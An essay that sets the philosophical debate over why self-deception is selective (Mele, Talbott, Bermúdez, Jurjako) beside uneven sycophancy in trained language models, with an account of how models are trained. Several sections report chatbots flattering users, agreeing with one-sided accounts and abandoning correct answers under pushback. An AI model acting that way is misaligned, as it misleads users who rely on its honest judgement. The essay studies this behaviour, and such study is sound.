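# The selectivity problem in self-deception and the uneven distortions of trained language models

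## Self-deception, biased belief and how language models are trained

Self-deception is forming or keeping a false belief against one's evidence because of what one wants or feels. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how it happens and about why people deceive themselves about only some of the things they want to be true. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question. Their answers sometimes distort the facts in the direction a user would like, and do so more on some subjects than on others.

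*Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem* (Jurjako, 2013) describes a mother at her son's trial for murder. She hears all of the prosecutor's evidence, which would be more than enough to convince an unbiased observer of his guilt, but she still firmly believes that he is innocent. Suppose we add that in the same month a doctor tells her she needs a serious operation. She badly wants that to be false too, but she believes the doctor.

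In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot only her side of a quarrel with her partner, and the chatbot agrees that he is "definitely gaslighting" her. A few minutes later she mentions the dose of a painkiller she plans to take, which is twice the safe dose, and the chatbot corrects her. Both parts of the example are ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's own model, gives the gaslighting verdict as an example of misplaced agreement and lists medication dosage among users' high-stakes questions.

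The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez gave the name "selectivity problem" to the question of why distortion occurs in some cases and not in others. He raised it as an objection to accounts of self-deception that do not involve an intention. For the chatbot, the corresponding question is whether its training data and the rewards its developers used fully explain where its distortions occur, or whether an intention is needed to explain part of the pattern.

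### With and without an intention

Nearly everything about self-deception is disputed, including its definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) warns. The entry's minimal description extends the definition above by noting that self-deceivers may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Beyond that description, philosophers disagree mainly about whether self-deception is intentional.

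On an intentionalist account, a self-deceiver intends to make himself hold the belief. Jurjako introduces the view with Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that the evidence as a whole points to failure, and the thought of failing again pains him. According to Davidson, he then reasons much like a builder who wants concrete and so mixes water, cement and sand. He wants to end the pain, sees that believing he will pass would end it, and forms and carries out an intention to believe it. Self-deception on this account works like an ordinary lie, except that the liar and the victim are the same person. The account therefore clearly distinguishes self-deception from an honest mistake, and it helps explain why we readily blame self-deceivers. Bermúdez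 defends a weaker intentionalist view, on which it is enough that the person intends to acquire the belief, even if he did not start out thinking it false.

Two paradoxes led many philosophers to give up the view that self-deception is intentional. The static paradox is that someone who lies to himself must simultaneously believe a claim is false, as the liar, and true, as the victim. The dynamic paradox is that he must carry out a plan to mislead himself even though knowing about the plan should make it fail.

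Most intentionalist answers divide the person. Some do this over time, as in the case of an official who destroys the records of her crimes, plants false diary entries, counts on forgetting that she did so, and a year later sincerely believes the diary. Others divide the mind into parts and hide the deceiving part from the deceived one. The official's case seems possible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that self-deception often seems to happen in an instant, as when an author reads a damning referee's report and goes on thinking well of her article. Dividing the mind covers such cases but requires a more elaborate psychology than most philosophers want to accept.

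On a deflationary account, desire or emotion biases how a person treats evidence, and the person ends up with a false belief without having intended to. The best-known version is in *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997), which begins with the word "deceived". Someone who remarks that, unless he is deceived, his keys are in the car means only that he might be mistaken. If "deceived" can mean simply "mistaken", the concept of self-deception doesn't have to be modelled on lying, and the paradoxes need not arise.

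Mele's evidence that motives bias belief includes an experiment by Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine caused fibrocystic disease in women and that advanced stages of the disease were associated with breast cancer. They then rated how convinced they were on a six-point scale. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made a much smaller difference among the men, whom the article did not threaten. In a study where the reported hazards were modest, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared.

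The experiment shows that a motive changed how people took the same text. It does not prove that no hidden intention was at work, but the deflationary argument doesn't need such proof. It holds only that a simpler explanation is enough. A worried reader looks harder for flaws in the article, or reads it less carefully, and either would produce the result without any plan to end up unconvinced.

The account also relies on what psychologists call cold bias, which is bias in handling evidence that arises without any desire. People tend to think that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. People who test a hypothesis look more often for instances that confirm it than for ones that count against it. Nobody intends these errors. Mele proposes that a desire can trigger the same processes, for example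 by making welcome data more vivid or by bringing a welcome hypothesis to mind first. The result is motivated bias, which is bias caused by a desire or emotion.

### Four conditions and four ways of mistreating evidence

Mele offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief. With *p* for the claim that the person comes to believe, they are:

1. The belief that *p* is false.
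2. The person treats data that are relevant to *p*, or at least seem so, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so by a nondeviant route.
4. The data the person has at the time give greater warrant for not-*p* than for *p*.

The falsity condition only reflects the meaning of "deceived". The word "nondeviant" excludes freak accidents. In Jurjako's illustration, the mother is looking for evidence to clear her son when she slips on a wet floor, hits her head and wakes up believing him innocent. Her wish led to the belief, but nobody would call that self-deception.

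Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a case can fail to meet one and still count as self-deception. Mele thinks the fourth is unnecessary because someone who collects evidence selectively may find that it does favour *p*, even though other evidence within easy reach would have counted against *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he added two conditions in 2012 in response to critics. The first is that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance that *p* is false. The second is that the belief that *p* comes from reflective reasoning that the person wrongly regards as properly directed.

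The second condition is the most important, and Mele explains it by describing four ways a desire can lead someone to mishandle evidence.

- *Negative misinterpretation* is failing to count data against *p* that one would easily have counted against it without the desire. The mother may decide that her son's fingerprints on the murder weapon do not tell against him.
- *Positive misinterpretation* is taking data that count against *p* as support for it. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, takes her refusal to date him as playing hard to get.
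- *Selective focusing* is attending to the welcome evidence and away from the rest. Ann's attention shifts whenever the signs of her husband's affair come to mind.
- *Selective evidence-gathering* is overlooking easily available evidence against *p* while finding much less accessible evidence for it. A historian who hopes that Plato shared her view scours the texts for passages that suggest he did.

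Some of this is deliberate. Ann may tell herself that dwelling on her suspicions is a waste of time, and act on that. The deflationary account allows for plenty of intentional action on the way to self-deception, but denies that she does it in order to acquire a false belief. The selectivity problem concerns a gap in the four conditions, which include no rule for when a desire will bias the treatment of evidence and when it won't.

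### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the weights.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar. A model with further training gives the name and the dates of his two terms,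 then stops.

That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of chosen prompts and good responses to them, and the model learns to answer questions as an assistant would.

The next ingredient is preference data, records of which of two or more replies a human or another model judged better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that later work treats as standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for fine-tuning and then ranked the model's replies to other prompts. The researchers used rankings for roughly 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a single score, higher for replies the contractors would probably prefer. They acknowledged that these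 preferences were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers themselves, not human values in any broader sense.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this many times. Some instead use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights directly from the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. Many also add a stage that rewards correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In commercial systems, the reward often combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things the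 company's reward signals are meant to measure, and notes that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

### Sycophancy, and what reward does to a model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the facts or merits support. Researchers measure several behaviours under this name, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's politics, or assuring someone who behaved badly that he did nothing wrong. Its frequency also varies by topic. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which users asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

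A common explanation for sycophancy is the preference stage of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if the people who compare replies tend to favour those that accept the user's premise, a reward model can learn the rule that agreement is good, and reinforcement learning will then amplify it. This fits an episode in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, then began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

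But preference training can't fully explain sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of five model lineages and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Giving up an answer merely because the user objected was largely absent from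 base models and appeared after later training.

The two studies partly disagree. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 78% on giving up correct answers under rebuttal, so the behaviour was already present before later training. But their rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, while the other study used a plain objection with no reason or alternative answer, and that may account for much of the difference. Both studies also used small models, of at most about eight billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the systems most people use. Still, they are good reason to look for the sources of sycophancy in the training data as a whole as well as in the reward.

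Reward does not play the part that desire plays in the mother's case. It is a number that the training procedure uses to decide how to change the weights, and is not itself something the model wants. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a system, which leaves open what the resulting system will pursue, if anything. Whether some models could come to value reward is a separate and disputed question. The timing also differs. The mother's wish is present while she listens to the prosecutor, but by the time a user describes her quarrel, all that remains of the training rewards is their effect on the weights.

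The comparison requires only that models' answers depart from the evidence in a patterned way, which researchers can measure without settling what, if anything, a model believes. Yao and colleagues measure this with multiple-choice questions. They subtract the log probability of a particular wrong answer from the log probability of the model's own answer, and call the difference the gap. Then they insert a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and measure the gap again. They call the amount by which it shrinks the push.

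Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 80% and B 10%, and that after the user's remark these become 50% and 40%. The gap in log probability falls from about 2.1 to 0.2, which is a large shift, but the model still answers C. If it had started at 45% for C and 40% for B, a much smaller shift would have changed the answer. A count of changed answers therefore depends on both how strongly the user's view influences the model and how large a lead the original answer had. A model may change its answers often on a subject because those answers had only a small lead to begin with.

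## The intentionalist argument that only an intention explains where bias occurs

A driver notices that her brake pedal gives less resistance each time she presses it, because the brakes are leaking fluid. Her fear grows with every press, until nothing would relieve her more than believing that the brakes work normally. She is still unlikely to believe it. Jurjako (2020) discusses this example in *Samoobmana, namjere i pučko-psihološko objašnjenje djelovanja*, an article in Croatian, and takes it from a 1995 paper by the philosopher William Talbott. Talbott argues that if a strong desire and the prospect of relief were enough to bias belief, the driver would deceive herself. Something else must distinguish her from people who do deceive themselves, such as the mother at the trial, and both Talbott and Bermúdez think it is an intention.

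Their arguments, combined and in their strongest form, come to this:

1. There are matched cases, in which someone wants two things to be true equally strongly, with equally good evidence against each and as much at stake, but treats the evidence with bias in only one of them.
2. Whatever explains the difference must itself differ between the cases.
3. A deflationary account can appeal only to the desire, the feelings that go with it and the state of the evidence, and these are the same in both cases.
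4. So a deflationary account cannot explain the difference.
5. An intention to acquire the belief could be present in one case and absent in the other, and its presence would explain the bias.
6. No other difference would explain it as well.
7. So in the biased case, the person intends to acquire the belief.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it doesn't depend on anyone having observed the intention. It would also answer a challenge from Mele, who allows that people could have hidden intentions to deceive themselves but asks whether such intentions are the only or best explanation of any data. The uneven occurrence of bias would be data of that kind.

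### Acting on an intention without knowing it

Neither philosopher is describing someone who consciously decides to fool himself. Talbott (1997), in *Does self-deception involve intentional biasing?*, agrees with Mele that self-deception is not intentional deception, but holds that the person intends to bias his own thinking in favour of *p*. Talbott counts an action as intentional if it depends on the person's beliefs and desires in a way that responds to evidence and reasoning, including reasoning about how to get what he wants, and none of this has to be conscious.

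An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky makes the idea seem less strange. Participants held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer tolerate it. The experimenters then told some that increased tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and others that decreased tolerance was. On a second trial, participants tended to shift their tolerance in the healthy direction, and most denied having tried to. Mele accepts that many did try, and that they sincerely believed they had not. So Mele and the intentionalists agree that people can act for a purpose without knowing it, but they disagree about whether ordinary self-deception gives us any reason to think this is happening.

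In a 1997 commentary printed with Mele's article, Bermúdez explains why the intention need not defeat itself. It is an intention to believe *p* whether or not *p* is true, so the person doesn't have to think of it as a plan to believe something false. He might even remember setting out to believe *p*, and conclude that the evidence turned out to be strong enough to convince him anyway. And an intention can't disrupt his plan if he hasn't brought it to mind, even if he could.

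### Talbott's model of rational biasing

One of Talbott's two reasons for expecting an intention comes from Bayesian decision theory. In this theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Deciding whether to believe *p* has four possible outcomes. The table gives them invented utilities for the mother, where *p* is that her son is innocent, and for the driver, where *p* is that the brakes work.

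| Outcome | Mother | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Believes *p*, and *p* is true | 10 | 10 |
| Believes *p*, and *p* is false | 6 | −100 |
| Does not believe *p*, and *p* is false | 1 | 0 |
| Does not believe *p*, and *p* is true | 2 | 8 |

According to Talbott, a person wants to believe *p* whether or not it is true if she ranks both outcomes in which she believes it above both outcomes in which she doesn't. The mother's numbers fit this pattern. A person who wants an accurate belief prefers to believe *p* if it is true and not to believe it if it is false. The driver's numbers fit this second pattern.

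Suppose the mother and the driver each give *p* a probability of 10%. For the mother, believing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and not believing is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If slanting the evidence would raise her chance of ending up a believer from 20% to 70%, she gains half of the 5.3 difference, or about 2.7, by slanting it. She should therefore slant it unless the effort outweighs that gain. For the driver, believing is worth −89 and not believing 0.8, so slanting the evidence towards *p* would make the driver much worse off.

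The mother's result does not depend on the odds. Write *q* for the probability of *p*, and U₁ to U₄ for the utilities in the order of the table. The advantage of believing over not believing is

*q*(U₁ − U₄) + (1 − *q*)(U₂ − U₃).

Both brackets are positive for the mother, so the total is positive whatever *q* is. The calculation assumes that slanting the evidence doesn't affect whether her son is innocent. Talbott adds some auxiliary assumptions, which he regards as usually uncontroversial, and concludes that someone with her preferences will at least try to bias her thinking if she can choose whether to do so. Acquiring the resulting belief is a rational way for her to get what she wants, even though the belief itself is irrational given the evidence.

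Talbott's definition is stricter than the calculation requires, so the model applies to more people than the definition suggests. A real mother would probably rather have an innocent son whom she doubts than a guilty one whom she trusts. She would then rank the table's last outcome higher than its second, so by Talbott's definition she does not want to believe regardless of the truth. But the calculation depends only on whether she prefers believing to not believing if he is innocent, and whether she does if he is guilty, and she may still prefer believing in both cases.

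However, the model has a serious weakness as support for the selectivity argument, because it already distinguishes the mother from the driver by their preferences, before any intention is involved. Mele makes this objection to Talbott's 1995 paper, which ranks the preferences in the same way. Someone who most wants to avoid believing *p* falsely will be strongly motivated to find out whether *p* is true, and this may block any tendency to bias. Someone who would be glad to believe *p* whether or not it is true lacks this protection. If so, the two rankings could lead people to treat the evidence differently without choosing to. Mele also denies that people typically have the choice the model assumes. The calculation shows what a person would do well to choose if she could, but it is not evidence that she makes a choice.

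### Whether a "blind" mechanism could be so resourceful

Talbott gives more weight to his other reason for believing in the intention, the resourcefulness of self-deceivers. On Mele's account, he says, apparent strategies are only by-products of "blind" processes that the desire triggers. He thinks this is about right for simple wishful belief but hard to believe of people who skilfully fend off the particular suggestion that they believe *p* because they want to. They have good reason to do so, since accepting it would tend to undermine the belief. His example is the Freemen, white supremacists who defended their doctrines by quoting selectively, reinterpreting conflicting evidence and intimidating people. He acknowledges that nobody is close to designing a decisive experiment.

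Mele replies with the case of Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father died some months ago. He often left her behind when he went to play ball with her brothers. Beth lingers over photographs of happy times with him and turns her mind away from memories of being left behind, and she comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else. Much of what she does is intentional, but the pleasure of looking at the photographs is enough to explain why she looks at them, so she need not intend to deceive herself. Similarly, someone who intentionally flips a light switch and so starts an electrical fire has not intentionally started a fire.

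Beth's case explains well why people drift towards comforting evidence. It explains the Freemen less convincingly, because Beth never has to defend her belief against a challenger. A deflationary account can probably be extended to cover them, because people can misread or ignore evidence that they believe something only because they want to, just as they do with evidence for other unwelcome claims. The Freemen's ingenuity does indicate that they are reasoning for a purpose, but that purpose might be to win an argument or avoid embarrassment.

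In another commentary on Mele's article, the philosopher Christian Perring describes a person whose purpose is fully conscious. Sam has been through two bitter divorces, and a close friend tells him that his wife has been out with another man. He tells himself he won't think about it, turns on the television, drinks a few beers and manages not to consider the evidence again for weeks. Perring regards this as intentional self-deception. Mele answers that Sam may have intended only to avoid the subject, not to protect his belief that his wife is faithful.

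If Mele is right about Sam, the selectivity argument has a gap, because an intention can explain where self-deception occurs without being an intention to believe anything. Sam's decision could well explain why he stayed deceived when another husband with the same fears and the same news did not.

### Cold bias and the revision problem

Mele holds that a desire can set off the same processes that produce cold bias. In his 1997 commentary, Bermúdez objects that the analogy is false. People tend to be swayed by how easily something comes to mind, whatever the subject. Self-deception is selective, since we are not biased at all about many things we very much want to be true. A process that operates regardless of subject therefore seems a poor model for self-deception.

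But cold bias also varies. Mele cites findings that people show less confirmation bias when experimenters tell them to search their memories equally for evidence for and against a hypothesis, and that they become less confident of their answers when asked for reasons to doubt them. The vividness of information depends partly on a person's interests and on how near the events are in time and space. In later work, Mele adds that how much confirmation bias people show depends on whether they consider a hypothesis from a neutral position or as someone whose job is to catch cheats. Nobody supposes that they intend to be biased in one position and not in the other.

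A process can also operate all the time but cause errors only occasionally. People who judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind are often right, because common things often come to mind easily. But they underestimate how many words have "r" as their third letter, because words are hard to recall by their third letter. Their uneven mistakes are not evidence that they use this habit only some of the time.

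Bermúdez could fairly answer that none of this explains why a desire biases the mother about her son and not about her operation. But it does show that we can't conclude from a bias's selectivity alone that the person intends it.

Bermúdez's companion objection, the revision problem, is about keeping a belief. Two people believe *p* and want it to be true equally strongly. Both then meet the same evidence against it. One gives up the belief, while the other refuses to accept that the evidence counts against *p*. Bermúdez argues that the desire cannot produce the bias on its own, because then both people would be biased. He explains the difference by proposing that only the second person intends to cause himself to believe *p*.

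This is the less persuasive of the two problems, because two people can differ in so many ways. Bermúdez stipulates only that they want *p* equally. They may still differ in how far they trust the source of the evidence, how used they are to admitting mistakes, or how well they would cope if *p* were false. Comparing one person's response on two subjects at least keeps much of that person's character constant. In a 2000 paper that Jurjako quotes, Bermúdez himself insists that the selectivity problem is not about how two people in similar situations can come to believe different things.

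Bermúdez also changed his answer to the selectivity problem between the two papers. In 1997, he used an intention to solve the revision problem but a desire to solve the selectivity problem. He held that the self-deceiver wants *p* to be true and also wants to believe it, and that in the unbiased cases the desire to believe is missing. That gives intentionalism little support, since a deflationary account can include a desire to believe as readily as any other desire. Mele replied that this desire was also unlikely to be enough, because not everyone who wants to believe something ends up believing it. By 2000, according to the passages that Jurjako quotes, Bermúdez too was saying that even someone who wants *p* to be true and wants to believe it will not inevitably form the belief. He now said that the person must also intend to bring it about that they believe *p*.

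### Don's two opportunities to deceive himself

Mele examines the argument through the case of Don, an academic. While Don was revising an article, he wanted it to be ready for publication, not least because other work was piling up. But he didn't persuade himself that it was ready, and he spent another week looking for new objections to rebut and making his prose clearer. He then submitted it, and the journal rejected it. Don hoped the journal was wrong, read the referees' comments, and decided that the referees had misunderstood a crucial but complex point. This time he was deceiving himself. A few weeks later he reread the article and the comments more impartially and saw that the criticisms were entirely justified.

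Mele makes the two occasions as alike as he can. Don wanted the article to be ready as strongly as he later wanted the rejection to be a mistake. His evidence that it was ready was at least as strong as his later evidence that the journal was wrong, and his evidence that it needed more work was no stronger than his later evidence that the journal was right. An intentionalist will say that after the rejection Don unconsciously decided to deceive himself, and that he had made no such decision while revising.

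Mele then asks why Don made the decision on one occasion and not on the other. Presumably some further difference between the occasions explains that. But if there is a further difference, it might explain the bias directly, and the intentionalist needs an argument that it can't. Mele suggests one candidate. While revising, Don had a strong desire to avoid submitting an article that wasn't ready, and this could have blocked any tendency to bias. After the rejection, he had at most a weak desire to avoid wrongly thinking the referees mistaken. (Deflationary accounts develop this suggestion into a general theory, on which the cost of error sets how much confidence a person needs before accepting a claim.)

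The reply leaves open the possibility that Don had an intention. On the intentionalist's account, the further difference leads to an intention, which then leads to the bias, whereas on Mele's account it leads to the bias directly. Both accounts fit the two occasions equally well, so comparing the occasions gives no reason to think Don had an intention. Intentionalists would have to find support for that claim elsewhere.

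Talbott's definition of an intentional action suggests what evidence intentionalists might look for. If Don is biasing his thinking intentionally, what he does should respond to information about how to get what he wants. Suppose he learns that rereading the referees' comments always leaves him less sure that they are wrong. If he then starts finding reasons not to reread them, while his desire for the journal to be mistaken stays the same, that is some evidence that he is pursuing the belief as a goal. It would not be conclusive, since he might avoid the comments because they are unpleasant to read. But the contrast between the two occasions can't provide this kind of evidence on its own.

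Mele's argument applies equally to the chatbot that flattered a user about her quarrel and corrected her about the painkiller. Someone who claims that the model intended to please her only about the quarrel would have to explain why it had that intention only there. If the explanation is that its training differed between the two subjects, that difference might explain the flattery without any intention.

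### Jurjako's dilemma

An intentionalist could deny that there has to be a further difference. Perhaps two situations can be alike in every respect that matters until the person forms an intention in one of them. Jurjako (2013) argues that we would then have to explain the intention instead. When we explain why Jennifer went to the shop, we say that she wanted sweets and believed she could buy some there. Adding that she intended to go doesn't explain why she went, because her reasons explain both the intention and the trip. Similarly, if an intention is supposed to explain why somebody deceived himself on a particular occasion, we can ask why he formed it then. People often strongly want to believe something and never form an intention to believe it.

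He asks us to imagine two people who are psychologically identical until one of them forms the intention, or one person in the same state at two times. Either the intention arose by chance, in which case the intentionalist has no explanation of why bias occurs where it does, or the person consciously decided to acquire the belief.

Conscious decisions of this kind are possible. Mele describes an unhappy atheist who is convinced, much as Pascal advised, that he would be better off believing in God. He deliberately tries to acquire the belief by going to services and spending time with religious people. But most self-deceivers are nothing like him, and deflationary accounts can easily accommodate the few who are. A conscious decision also leaves open the question of why he made it then and not earlier.

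Jurjako's objection is stronger than a simpler one that Mele also makes, that intentions often fail. People intend to hit the bull's-eye and miss, so an intention to believe *p* doesn't guarantee the belief. But as Jurjako points out in the 2020 article, intentionalists can reasonably answer that an intention produces its result when nothing interferes. Bermúdez doesn't think his opponents can say the same about desire, because he holds that a desire for *p* to be true is not enough to cause bias even when all other things are equal. He can defend that asymmetry only if intentions need no further condition to arise, which Jurjako questions.

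Mele later reached a similar conclusion, arguing that if selectivity is a problem for the deflationary view, it is just as serious a problem for those who appeal to an intention to solve it.

### Framing as a source of intentions

Bermúdez (2017) replies to the dilemma in *Self-deception and Selectivity*. He agrees that chance is no answer and that ordinary self-deception does not begin with deliberation. He also accepts that a person's standing beliefs and desires do not determine what that person intends. But he thinks Jurjako leaves out a range of possibilities between chance and conscious choice, because an intention can also arise from how a person sees a situation.

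Bermúdez takes the idea from Aristotle, who analysed action as following from a general premise and a particular one. Someone may believe that a certain kind of person should perform a certain kind of act, but do nothing until he sees that he is that kind of person and that this is that kind of act. For Aristotle, seeing this is closer to perception than to reasoning. Bermúdez calls it framing. It can be as simple as noticing which other situation this one most resembles, giving one feature more prominence than another, or attaching a feeling to it.

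His example is a husband who is convinced that his wife is faithful in spite of all the evidence. What matters is how the husband frames his own believing, not how he frames her behaviour, which is more likely to be a result of the self-deception than its source. He might see believing in her as an act of trust and loyalty. He wants to be a loyal man, so he intentionally comes to believe in her, without ever deliberating about whether to.

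This account of how someone could intend to believe something is more plausible than either option in the dilemma. It also seems to explain some actual differences between cases. The mother can see believing in her son as standing by him, but it is much harder to see loyalty in believing that a doctor has made a mistake about one's own operation, or that leaking brakes work.

Jurjako raises two objections in the 2020 article. One is that a frame need not produce an intention. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frederic Schick about George Orwell, who had gone to Spain to fight fascists in the Civil War. Orwell had an enemy soldier in his sights, but the man was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell saw him as a fellow human being and no longer wanted to shoot. Seeing the man differently removed a desire without creating a new intention.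 Likewise, a husband who sees himself as someone who isn't jealous, and wants to be that sort of person, might treat the evidence about his wife with bias without intending to believe anything. So a deflationary account can use frames too.

The other objection is that the original question still arises. A frame might come between a person's desires and his intention, or shape his desires and beliefs before they lead to one. Either way, we can ask why it resulted in an intention to believe on this occasion. Many husbands regard trust as a form of loyalty and still believe the evidence when they see it.

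Framing creates a further difficulty for premise 6, the claim that no other difference explains the bias as well as an intention does. Suppose that the husband deceives himself about his wife but not about his business partner, although he wants both to be honest equally. Bermúdez can say that the husband saw trusting his wife as loyalty and trusting his partner as a commercial risk. That may well be why he was biased only about his wife, but then the frame is the further difference that Mele asked for, and it explains where the bias occurred. The intention, if there is one, is a step between the frame and the bias. To show that the intention does more, Bermúdez would need a pair of cases with the same frame, desire and evidence, in which only the intention differed. He would then have to say where that intention came from, which is Jurjako's question again.

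Jurjako raises the same question about a proposal from neuroscience. He reports that Federico Lauria and Delphine Preissmann, writing in 2018, explain selectivity by dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain anticipate rewards. They argue that the same desire biases belief only when the dopamine system dominates other parts of the brain and directs attention to welcome information. They admit that they can't say why it dominates only in some cases, but they think they don't have to, because solving the selectivity problem requires explaining how biased and unbiased cases differ, not predicting them. Jurjako is not satisfied, since dopamine activity may be part of what a desire is in the brain, and we would then still need to explain why the desire prevailed in this case. He thinks that personality traits supply part of the answer, and that they can do so on either theory of self-deception.

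Intentionalists could use Lauria and Preissmann's defence too, but they would then have to give up the claim that only an intention explains where bias occurs. If a solution only has to name something present in the biased cases and absent from the others, an intention qualifies, but so does a dopamine surge, a frame or a ranking of preferences, and selectivity gives no reason to prefer the intention. If a solution must also explain why that thing is present in one case and not in the other, naming an intention is not enough.

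## The deflationary answer that the cost of error decides where bias occurs

While Don was revising his article, wrongly believing that it was ready could have led to an avoidable rejection. After the rejection, wrongly believing that the referees had misunderstood him would do him little harm and would spare his pride. Mele's general theory of where bias occurs builds on such differences. He takes it from the psychologists James Friedrich (1993) and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman (1996), who studied how people test hypotheses in everyday life.

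*When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012) summarises the basic idea that people testing everyday hypotheses are mainly concerned to avoid costly errors. The errors are false beliefs, and their cost includes missed opportunities. The cost is what a person could reasonably expect, given what she wants and believes, if she thought about it, though she need not actually do so.

These costs set two thresholds for each hypothesis. The acceptance threshold is the lowest confidence in the hypothesis at which she will believe it and stop testing it. The rejection threshold is the lowest confidence in its falsity at which she will believe it false and stop. Both thresholds also depend on the cost of information, which is the effort and resources needed to gather and think through more evidence. The two can be very different. Someone who has picked a wild mushroom will want to be almost certain before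 she concludes that it is edible, but a fairly slight suspicion will be enough for her to conclude that it isn't.

Someone who dreads wrongly concluding that *p* is false more than she dreads wrongly believing *p* is more likely to end up believing *p*, partly because her threshold for believing it is lower. Her aversion also changes how she tests the hypothesis. She will tend to look mainly for evidence in favour of *p*, notice it more readily, and take neutral evidence as support. Friedrich calls such habits "automatic test strategies". Mele, who accepts only a qualified version of the theory, argues that she can fall into them without believing that they will help her avoid the error she dreads. The account would hardly be deflationary if she looked for welcome evidence because she saw that as a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, since she would then be close to carrying out the kind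 of plan that Talbott describes.

### Gordon's parents and his colleagues

Mele applies the theory to Gordon, a CIA agent accused of treason. In Jurjako's retelling, Gordon's parents and colleagues have the same information and all want him to be innocent. His parents conclude that he is innocent, but his colleagues conclude that he is guilty. For the parents, wrongly believing their son a traitor would be worse than wrongly believing him innocent. For the colleagues, wrongly believing him innocent would be worse, because their lives depend on getting the verdict right.

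Some numbers help to show how this could work. Both the numbers and the formula are only an illustration, and neither is Mele's. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence, that Gordon is innocent. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly accepting that he is innocent, and *b* the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*a*. Rejecting is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *qb*. Accepting is the cheaper option when (1 − *q*)*a* is less than *qb*, which is the same as

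*q* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| | *a* | *b* | Threshold for accepting innocence | Verdict at *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | Innocent |
| Colleagues | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | Guilty |

At a probability of 0.3, the parents' expected cost is 0.7 if they accept and 1.2 if they reject. The colleagues' expected cost is 2.8 if they accept and 0.3 if they reject. Doubling both of a group's costs would not change its threshold, which depends only on their ratio. So two people can care equally about a question and want the same answer equally, yet need very different amounts of evidence to accept it.

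But the formula can't fully explain what the parents believe. Someone who still thinks Gordon is probably guilty doesn't believe in his innocence in any ordinary sense, and Mele suggests, for readers who think in degrees of belief, that believing *p* means having more than 0.5 confidence in it. A threshold of 0.2 might be the point at which the parents will treat the question as closed. To be sincerely convinced, they must also become more confident, and the effect of costs on testing helps explain how they do. If they dwell on Gordon's loyalty as a boy and read every ambiguous document in his favour, they may end up 80% sure that he is innocent when the evidence makes it 30% likely.

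The formula also covers only an immediate choice, whereas people can usually keep testing. Suppose an enquiry that would settle the matter has a cost of 0.5 on the same scale. At a probability of 0.3, the parents would do better to enquire, because accepting the claim without enquiry has an expected cost of 0.7. The colleagues would do better to reject it immediately, at an expected cost of 0.3. A low threshold for accepting a claim therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will stop looking into it. If the parents do stop, enquiry must also have a high cost for them, perhaps because they dread what they would find.

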